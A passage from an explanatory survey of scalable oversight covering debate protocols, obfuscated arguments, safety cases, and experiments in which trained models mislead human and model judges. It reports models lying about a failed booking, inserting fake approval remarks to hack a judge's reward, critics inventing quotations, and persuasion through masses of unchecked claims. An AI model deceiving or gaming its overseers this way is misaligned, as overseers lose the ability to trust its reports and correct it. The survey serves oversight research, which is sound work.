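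The team developed these rules mostly by playing against itself and fixing whatever went wrong. This is good evidence that the tricks exist and that a rule can counter each of them, but it doesn't show how often judges reach the right answer under the rules.

### An error that neither side can find

One trick still worked under all of these rules. Barnes and Christiano call it an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can feasibly find.

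Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 100-step argument that only works if every step is right. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob knows for other reasons that the answer is false, but he can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge has time to check five steps. If she picks them at random, she has a 5% chance of finding the error. The other 95% of the time, she sees five correct steps and an opponent who can't point to a mistake.

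Now suppose that Alice is right and her argument has 100 correct steps. Bob is lying, and he too says that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge checks five steps and finds them correct. If she initially thought the argument was equally likely to have one error or none, these checks lower the probability of an error only from 50% to 48.7%. To have a 95% chance of catching a single error, she would have to check 95 steps, so the debate would save her almost no work. Obfuscated arguments win if the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent can't find the error, but honest long arguments also lose if she rejects every argument in which the opponent says there must be one.

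A misleading argument is easy to construct. Suppose a debater, Alice, picks a related statement that she thinks is as likely to be true as false, such as that a payment system's message queue keeps its order under heavy load. She then claims first that the statement is true, and second that if it is true, her answer is right. When her answer is wrong, exactly one of these claims is false. It is the second if the queue does keep its order, and the first if it doesn't, but neither debater knows which. Alice can split each claim again in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of them false, so any given claim is more than 99% likely to be true.

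Cross-examination doesn't help, because Alice doesn't know where the error is either. In a cryptographic example, both debaters know from a standard test that a huge number has factors other than 1 and itself. Alice claims that none of them are below some value and none are above it. If Bob could reliably tell which claim is false, he could factor the number, which is infeasible. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. They are more worried by the physics questions they studied. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every one, and it would look like an honest argument.

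An honest expert often can't convince the judge by explaining how they know the answer. Their confidence may come from having solved many similar problems, while the judge needs an argument built from simple steps. That argument can be so long that the expert couldn't find a flaw in it either. Barnes and Christiano therefore give up the hope of reaching the complexity class NEXP. They think that, with debaters of realistic ability, the judge can trust only conclusions whose proof the debaters could write out in full and a randomized checker could verify. This class is called MA.

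Random checks still work for short arguments and for robust ones. If a 100-step argument can reach a false conclusion only when at least 50 of its steps are wrong, checking five steps at random would find an error in at least 97% of the cases where the conclusion is false.

### Writing the whole argument out

Later theorists set out to prove that honest debaters can win without unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare two approaches. The earlier is *doubly-efficient debate*, which works as follows:

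1. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge, and predicts how a person would judge each step.
2. Bob reads the argument and names a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge examines only that step.

Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice reviews several hundred studies and predicts whether a person would find clear flaws in each study's methods. Bob disputes one prediction, and the judge reads only that study. The number of human judgments stays the same however many studies there are, and an honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument. Obfuscation fails because Bob can check every step himself. In a version of the protocol that allows for disagreement among people, Alice predicts what share of them would say yes, and if Bob objects, the judge's side asks enough people to test her figure.

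The protocol requires long arguments. For a change to a large program, Alice would have to supply documentation that already answered every plausible criticism. If she relies on shortcuts learned from a vast amount of data, a version of her argument that people could follow may be too long for anyone to produce. The protocol also leaves the final decision to the judge. If most people would misjudge a certain kind of flaw, Alice wins by correctly predicting their mistake.

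### Betting on the parts

In *Prover-estimator debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debaters can again examine part of an argument more closely, but Bob no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice states an answer, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is to be right.
2. Alice splits her argument into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
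4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts. Alice scores if his new numbers conflict with his old one in the direction she predicted, and she scores more for a larger conflict.
5. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new numbers.

Suppose Alice arranges her flawed 100-step argument in ten groups of ten. Bob says that exactly one group contains an error but that he can't tell which, so he gives each group a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks one group, and Bob gives each of its ten steps a 99% chance of being correct. Alice then picks a step, and the judge finds it correct. Bob was off by one percentage point, so Alice earns almost nothing. Bob has said throughout that the argument as a whole fails, and his probabilities are consistent with that.

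But Bob can use the same numbers against an honest argument of 100 steps. The protocol therefore guarantees Alice a win only if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*. The number ρ (rho) measures stability. If each subclaim's probability changes by at most some small amount, the conclusion's probability may change by at most ρ times that amount.

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. If ten of the 40 turn out to point the other way, the majority disappears. If those ten are picked at random, each of the 40 studies has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, while the conclusion is certain to be overturned. The conclusion's probability changes four times as much as each study's, so ρ is 4. In an argument where all 100 steps have to be right, a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to make the conclusion certain to fail. Taken as a single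 group of subclaims, that argument has a ρ of 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement, because people should distrust any conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many rough judgments. This is reasonable, but it may exclude many honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano found that their honest physics arguments were often long chains too, in which a judge had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also argues that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as several studies that use the same faulty data.

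Unstable arguments make the protocol less useful but not less safe. Bob can hold his own on average against any argument a dishonest Alice makes, with not much more computation than she uses. But the protocol rejects a true answer if the only arguments available for it are unstable. An honest Alice's margin can also be small. The theorem guarantees her an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth a whole point.

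The first version of the proof defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### Good human input

The later proofs represent human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question in a single step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also uses an oracle. The proofs define the right answer as the one that someone could verify by consulting the oracle about every step. If people consistently misjudge some kind of question, their mistake is built into the definition of the right answer. An oracle also gives the same answer to the same question no matter what the debaters said earlier, so a debater in these models can't flatter the judge or wear her down.

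Anyone who wants to rely on debate therefore has to defend the quality of human judgment separately. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might do so. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer would have to show four things:

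- Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well give correct answers in almost all cases.
- The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
- The few remaining errors can't cause a disaster in that setting.

Good human input is one of the assumptions behind the second item, and Buhl and colleagues list it separately from the absence of obfuscated arguments. They imagine a procedure, too large to run, that explores every argument and counterargument and asks human judges about every branch. Debate is a shortcut to the result of that procedure. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but a bias they share makes the full procedure give the wrong answer, and debate would reproduce that answer even if it worked perfectly. Buhl and colleagues also note that a false argument can pass even when every judge is competent.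 If a debater uses a term in different senses in different subclaims, and the judges see only the ends of the branches, nobody may notice. Cross-examination catches this but prover-estimator debate does not, and the researchers hope that future protocols will combine the two.

A developer could test judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, but good results there might not carry over to other subjects. Human time is scarce, so a model would imitate the judges in most debates, and the developer would also have to show that the imitation is accurate. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong case overall.

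In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving looks for protocols that tolerate some systematic error by the judges. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide how much error to allow for. Buhl and colleagues limit their case to AI research partly because they expect less systematic bias there than on moral questions. But Irving, one of their co-authors, points out that many organizations plan to use such methods to automate safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. A debater could exploit that optimism.

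Even with good judges, debate guarantees the right conclusion only if at least one debater is honest. Kosoy contrasts this with the usual proof systems of complexity theory, in which no prover can convince the checker of a false statement. Barnes and colleagues wrote the condition into their instructions, which tell judges to assume that one debater never lies and to accept whatever both agree on. They argue that this assumption is harmless in theory, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy, the best play is honest and it doesn't matter how judges treat two liars. However, they had not fully worked out its effect on training, where neither debater starts out playing well. Irving and colleagues describe how training could also go wrong later, once both debaters have learned to be honest. With no lies to catch, they could forget how to catch them. One could then return to lying and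 win for a while, because a judge who follows Barnes and colleagues' instructions accepts any falsehood that the other debater fails to challenge.

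## How often human and model judges are misled in experiments

Experiments can measure how often a real judge accepts a falsehood, which the proofs about debate can't. Researchers choose questions whose answers they know, keep the answers from the judge, and count the mistakes.

Most studies report the judge's accuracy, which doesn't show how often the judge approved something faulty, the mistake that matters most for safety. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 programs, half of them faulty. If one wrongly rejects 20 sound programs and the other wrongly approves 20 faulty ones, both are 80% accurate, but only the second has let anything dangerous through. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical work on how people can verify a model's claims, therefore states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out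 the check incorrectly.

The usual baseline for debate is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer about half the time. Consultancy represents ordinary training on human approval, where no opponent disputes the AI's answer.

### When only the debaters can read the text

The early experiments used questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not clearly help judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline and found that judges did better with debate when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants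 and became less accurate, while debates between stronger language models made judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then trained models to win such debates, which made a model judge more accurate.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the mistakes in the human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. A second debater can fix this by quoting the passage that the first one left out. Like the revealed pixel in Irving and colleagues' photograph game, the quotation settles a point that the judge could not have settled alone.

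Hidden text therefore gives debate an advantage that it may not have elsewhere. A 2024 comparison led by Zachary Kenton included tasks on which judges and debaters had the same information. On those tasks, judges who heard a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question without one. Many overseers will also have the same information as the AI they oversee. For example, the reviewer of the bank's payment software can open every file, but she can't follow everything in it.

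### Judges with beliefs of their own

Two later studies tested people who already had opinions, many of them wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. These judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o advisers (debate) or one (consultancy) that could cite reference sources, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

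The small drop under consultancy conceals two large changes that nearly cancel out:

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Share of final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 135 | 89.6% |
| wrong | right | 83 | 74.7% |
| right | wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| wrong | wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it. Across the sessions with a misleading adviser, judges were wrong 39% of the time before the conversation and 63% after it. In the debates, which always included an adviser arguing for the falsehood, they ended up wrong 30% of the time. So an opponent roughly halved the success rate of a misleading argument, a much bigger effect than one would infer from the ten-point difference in average accuracy.

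Even confident judges were misled, and more often under consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser, than under debate. Among judges who started at least 70% sure of the right answer, 26.7% switched to the wrong answer under consultancy, compared with 13.1% under debate. Rahman and colleagues also computed a Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. Judges under consultancy would have scored better by always answering "50%", which gives a score of 0.25.

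The study has limits. Each person judged many claims in a row, so they could learn from one session to the next. Debate had a clear lead over consultancy among judges with mainstream views (15.2 percentage points), but its lead among sceptics (4.7 points) might be due to chance. The study also used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than today's best models.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human judges, who each took part in one session. The debaters had no hidden text. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a change that could easily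 be due to chance.

The judges' accuracy rose by 16 points, but it started below chance. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people, so its final score of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. A separate group read a debate and then answered a related question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct misinformed people, but a single verdict from such a judge would often be wrong.

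Discarding hesitant verdicts helps only partly. Across the people who judged alone and those who later discussed the case with others, verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but made up only 27.6% of all verdicts. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve on their individual verdicts.

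### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

In the two studies, the debaters were told which side to argue but were not asked to exploit particular weaknesses in the judge. To target such weaknesses, Liu and colleagues generated 68 debates about detective puzzles, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to rely on an early framing, extra length, logical fallacies or impressive jargon. The debaters had to keep to the facts of the story, which the judges had not read.

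The average shift towards the manipulated side was 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of trick range from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each kind to establish that any one works on its own.

Liu and colleagues also screened the debates, keeping a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The result therefore doesn't measure how well arbitrary rhetoric works. It may still be a fair guide to how well a trained debater's rhetoric would work, because training also keeps whatever has moved a judge before. A bigger limitation is that only one side used the tricks. In a debate between two copies of the same model, both would learn them, and the effects on the verdict might partly cancel.

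### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, called the false-positive rate. Training the models on approval raised this rate by 24.1 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18.3 points on programming problems, even though the models did not get better at either task.

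These figures need a large qualification. Researchers who wanted to build on the experiment found in its code that training had cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the model could read about 4,000. For most questions, this removed the part of the story that contained the answer. When they reran the training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

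The reward model (a program that predicts human approval) that scored the answers during training didn't see the story either. A model that can't find the right answer, and is scored by a program that can't check it, can raise its score mainly by sounding right. The programming task was less affected, but the code still cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

The critics then repeated one version of the reading task with full stories, a model that could read more text, and step-by-step reasoning. This time the model's accuracy rose along with its score. They attributed the original result to the missing text. But when they cut the stories again and kept the new model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy still didn't fall as the score rose, although it was lower than with the full stories. So the choice of model or the step-by-step reasoning may have mattered too. The critics did not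 repeat the tests with people.

Wen and colleagues replied that cutting inputs short is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had deliberately left the story out of one reward model's input, to imitate evaluators who have no time to check long sources. They also noted that judges in the hidden-text debates couldn't read the whole story either. The critics objected that the original paper did not mention this choice, and that the judges in those debates had other information to use.

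The human results still show that people accept many more wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound convincing, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products that optimized for user feedback.

Williams and Carroll's experiment avoids one of these objections, because in at least one of their tasks the model had the information it needed to be honest. In that task, a chatbot tried to book a ticket for a simulated user and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The model had been through safety training and rarely behaved badly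 at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on user feedback.

In another task, simulated users told a chatbot about problems such as a temptation to use drugs, and the model learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the one Williams and Carroll started with.

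They tried two main remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The model did, however, score better on the standard tests, so the remedy could make a harmful model look safer.
- They had another language model screen the conversations and remove those it considered harmful before training. This often helped, but no version worked well everywhere. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead steered users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

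The experimenters chose situations in which bad behaviour would be rewarded. Williams and Carroll concede that one of their tasks was unrealistic, because simulated users who took harmful advice went on to have a good experience and gave higher ratings. They also expect paid evaluators to be harder to exploit than users, since a model usually has no information about the evaluator who will score it and can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. This may be less reassuring for schemes with a single trusted overseer, because a system that questions the same person repeatedly can learn what works on that person.

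### Persuading the public

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

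The strongest human competitors were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

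The advantage seems to come from how much an AI can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached on how to beat it. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted how persuasive the conversations were.

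Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who had heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This is the most important finding for oversight, because overseers also have limited time, and anyone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes will struggle to check them.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to trained overseers. Participants were giving opinions about policies, not looking for errors. They had no reason to check what they heard, and no opponent pointed out false claims. A shift of 13 points on a scale of agreement may also leave a yes-or-no verdict unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues counted changes of opinion the same way whether people had learned an important fact or believed a false claim.

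AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). But the more knowledgeable participants were still members of the public, not experts with time to investigate. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An overseer who works with a system every day would not have months away from it.

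### Misleading a model judge

Developers increasingly use one model to judge another. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that explanations made wrong answers more convincing to 14 models that can process both text and images. The judges first assessed wrong answers without explanations. When a plausible explanation was added, they accepted between 36% and 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect". When the explanation offered no real support, they accepted 10%.

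Explanations written to persuade worked no better than ordinary ones, so a system can mislead these judges without trying to, just by explaining a wrong answer as it would a right one. Stronger judges were often less affected, and two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

Debate does not reliably protect model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models had often answered correctly before the debate, so there were more correct answers to overturn than wrong ones to fix.

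*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such mixed results. In its tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability and the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second condition makes sense, because a critic that is worse than the judge at spotting errors will find few that the judge would miss.

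Models of the same kind can reinforce one another's mistakes when they are added as extra judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave some of them true beliefs and others false ones, and had them discuss the case after the debate. Outvoted judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models with different assigned backgrounds. Discussion also raised the accuracy of seven such judges from 58.3% to 64.3%.

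### Training a model to win over the judge

All of these tests use models as they are. A harder test is to train a model against the judge for a long time, so that it can discover what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this with mathematics problems. (RLAIF is the method of training a model on another model's approval, and reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better.) The experiment had three roles:

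1. Alice, the model in training, writes a solution.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, writes a short critique of it.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's score is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest.

The judge never learned from its mistakes, and Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure what happened.

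Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her score kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began to insert remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, as if somebody had already approved her solution. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

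With Bob, these tricks did not become established, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Adding Bob raised Alice's best accuracy only modestly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded her directly for correct answers. The more important result is that her accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

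But Bob can fool the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads players to fool the judge by default unless designers restrict them. They limited critiques to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with people, a length limit also removed much of AI's persuasive advantage.

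Even with the word limit, Bob misled a weaker version of the judge by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. Instructions to be honest didn't help. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because doing so won votes.

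In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob only for convincing the judge of the truth. Bob improved slowly, although another test showed that Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent to learn from. Either way, this is a problem for the premise that the truth is easier to defend, because Bob could recognize a correct solution and still fail to convince the judge.

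Another team ran a similar experiment with smaller models and saw the critic learn a different trick. The critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The solutions still kept improving, so a misled judge does not always ruin training. However, this doesn't help developers who also want to rely on the judge's verdicts.

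*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found the same gap between judged and actual quality without long training, after generating many answers and keeping the one the judge liked best. The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time, fooling the judge can raise its apparent accuracy by at most five points, but if it is usually wrong, almost all of its apparent accuracy could come from wrong answers that the judge accepted.

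Judges that reason before they score are harder to fool, but a model trained against them for long enough can learn to exploit their weaknesses. When researchers trained models against such judges, the outputs scored very well partly because they exploited the judge, and they also deceived other model judges. People would not fall for all of these tricks. A human reviewer would notice, for example, a solution that pretended to contain her own verdict. Extra length and false quotations are more worrying because a person in a hurry might not check them.

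### Much more capable systems, over months

Nobody has tested an overseer against a system far more capable than the overseer in every relevant way. To count a judge's mistakes, experimenters need to know the right answers, so they use detective stories, competition mathematics and claims that experts have already checked. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a smaller model from the same family as the one it judged, and it could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems by itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that oversight of a superhuman system might fail in different ways, but argue that the comparison may still be appropriate if each generation of models judges the next.

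*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested what happens as the gap in ability grows by pitting models of many ability levels against one another in four games. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable dishonest debaters gained no advantage because the opposing debater improved too. At a fixed gap, debate also did best of the four games. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky and colleagues' full paper, notes that oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. The debate game also assumed that the two debaters would argue against each other, so it leaves out debaters that cooperate to mislead the judge.

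The experiments are also short. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, and the judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* read three turns of about 100 words from each debater. Experiments this short can show whether someone is misled about one question, but not whether an overseer stops checking after months of good answers or whether a system can learn one person's habits well enough to exploit them. Williams and Carroll tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce clearly worse behaviour than training on one or two steps did.

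Longer experiments with real people would be expensive and hard to justify. Williams and Carroll cite both reasons for using simulated users, even in short conversations. An experiment that trained a system on one person's approval for months, to measure lasting damage to that person's judgment, would risk causing that damage.

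## Harmful inputs to the human inside iterated amplification

Text can mislead the overseer in iterated amplification even though no debater is trying to win. In the earlier example of a person deciding whether to buy an old house, the copy of the assistant that looks into the roof reads a report from the seller, which argues persuasively but wrongly that slate roofs of that age never leak. The copy accepts this claim and repeats it to the buyer, who believes it. Training then teaches the assistant to give the same answer in one step. In the next round, the assistant itself tells the buyer that such roofs never leak, with no sign that the claim came from a seller.

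Here the harmful text starts as quoted data and becomes a sub-answer. The buyer can also pass it on by pasting the seller's argument into a question for another copy. Christiano worries more generally that a system that learns to imitate a person, or to earn their approval, will behave badly on the same inputs as that person.

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls an input an *attack* if it makes its reader stop cooperating with whoever asked the question. His examples are a misleading philosophical argument and blackmail. The first copy of the human to give in can send the same text to other copies. The more copies work on a question, the more likely it is that at least one will give in.

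### Rare failures and shared failures

Christiano separates two problems. *Reliability amplification* deals with rare, random failures. He imagines that he might feel an unexplained urge to do harm on one day in a million. Iterated amplification makes such failures more common. If ten copies work on a question, each failing 1% of the time, and a single failure spoils the answer, the group fails almost 10% of the time. An assistant that learns from this group starts the next round with that higher failure rate.

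The remedy is to give each step to several copies. Three copies discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and they vote on which answers are acceptable. Suppose that each copy fails 1 time in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three fail is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single copy.

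This calculation assumes that two sound copies can always outvote a bad one, which isn't guaranteed. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and sound copies can't recognize one another's answers as good, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%. A failing copy that is much cleverer than the other two might also persuade them.

*Security amplification* deals with attacks, where the failures are not independent. If an argument would convince the overseer to sabotage the work, it convinces all three copies, so the majority is wrong every time. Voting can even make things worse, because an argument that sways each copy 60% of the time sways a majority of three 64.8% of the time. Christiano therefore wants a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He measures security by how hard it is to find an attack, because an attack that nobody can find does no damage in practice.

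### Breaking the input into pieces

As a defence, he proposes that no copy should read enough of the input to be swayed by it. In the method he calls *meta-execution*, a message can refer to other messages, and a copy can pass these on or ask questions about them without opening them. Suppose reading the phrase "not playing solitaire" makes the overseer fail. One copy groups a list of characters into words without looking at them. Other copies read one word each and answer questions about it. Another copy learns only that the sentence denies that somebody is doing something. Together they work out what the sentence means, although none of them has read the whole phrase.

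The argument that this improves security has four steps:

1. Give every input a complexity, and let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person.
2. Splitting an input produces simpler pieces, down to some floor *k*⁰ below which nothing splits any further.
3. If *k*⁰ is lower than *k*ᴬ, the group can divide any input that is complex enough to contain an attack into pieces that are too simple to contain one.
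4. A group of such groups is harder still to attack, and so on.

Christiano defines complexity by imagining someone who makes up questions at random, half the time by thinking of a larger question and picking one of its sub-questions. A question that turns up with probability 1 in 2*ᵏ* has complexity *k*. "When did this happen?" is simple because it helps to answer many larger questions, such as whether the event caused the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. If every question has 16 sub-questions, a sub-question is simpler than its parent as long as more than 32 equally likely parents could have produced it, which means each split has to discard about five bits of information about the original question. Christiano says this can't be quite the right definition and hopes for a better one.

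Whether the simplest pieces are safe has to be tested. Christiano estimates that ten people could make up about two million test inputs a year, and that by concentrating on suspicious ones they could check the equivalent of 100 million. He would feel fairly safe relying on a careful overseer who only ever sees inputs from a set of 10⁸, and unsafe with a set of 10³⁰. Saunders calculates that these set sizes correspond to between 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. At the cautious end, each copy sees about one short sentence, which Saunders calls *low-bandwidth* oversight. In *high-bandwidth* oversight, a person can read whatever they like for between 15 minutes and a day.

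### What small pieces leave out

In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach could not work. According to *Prize for probable problems*, he gave half of it to Wei Dai for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) and the discussion around it.

Dai starts with the example of translation. A translator who reads a whole French sentence can put it into good English, but much of that skill is intuitive and can't be written down as rules. If each copy sees only a word or two, nobody uses that skill, and the translation gets worse. Dai argues that the same holds for being helpful. To carry out a request well, a person looks at the whole request to picture who is asking, notice ambiguous words, and weigh what the user asked for against what the user would object to. Someone who sees the request in fragments will take it too literally without realizing that it had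 another meaning.

The group could learn these things from outside sources, such as other people. But Dai points out that this brings back the original problem. Long conversations may corrupt the people being asked, and short ones won't convey what they know.

Christiano accepts that breaking tasks into small pieces loses some abilities. He would do it anyway and have the group use outside help, such as a dictionary or a human translator, while weighing the risks of that help. His main reply is that misunderstanding a user is different from working against them. Dai had asked about an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that its user would disapprove. Christiano counts this as incompetence. If the AI hid the hack because it expected the user to stop it, that would be the kind of failure he most wants to prevent. He hopes to find a small set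 of basic reasoning steps that never lead the group to work against its user, and to let competence, including the ability to understand people, grow with amplification. He called Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive.

The reply weakens the claim made for the scheme. A group that means well but misreads people can still do great damage. Dai thought such an AI would be more dangerous than an ordinary human assistant. Christiano was not convinced, because understanding the user is only one of the things that make an assistant safe.

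Showing the overseer only small pieces also weakens the reason for trusting a human. Saunders notes that if the overseer sees only inputs from a limited set, a table recording the answer to each one could replace the overseer. Nobody would trust a table for its common sense. Saunders concludes that under low-bandwidth oversight, people must first work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI then learns the result instead of learning to reason from humans. He warns against crediting amplification with both the common sense of a person who reads freely and the security of one who reads ten words at a time.

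Dai also concluded that if people act as "human transistors", designers might as well program the steps into a computer. Christiano answered that a person can do more with a small input than hand-written code can. More importantly, he said, even if the steps amounted to a known algorithm, that algorithm might be far too slow to run, and amplification could train a fast approximation to it.

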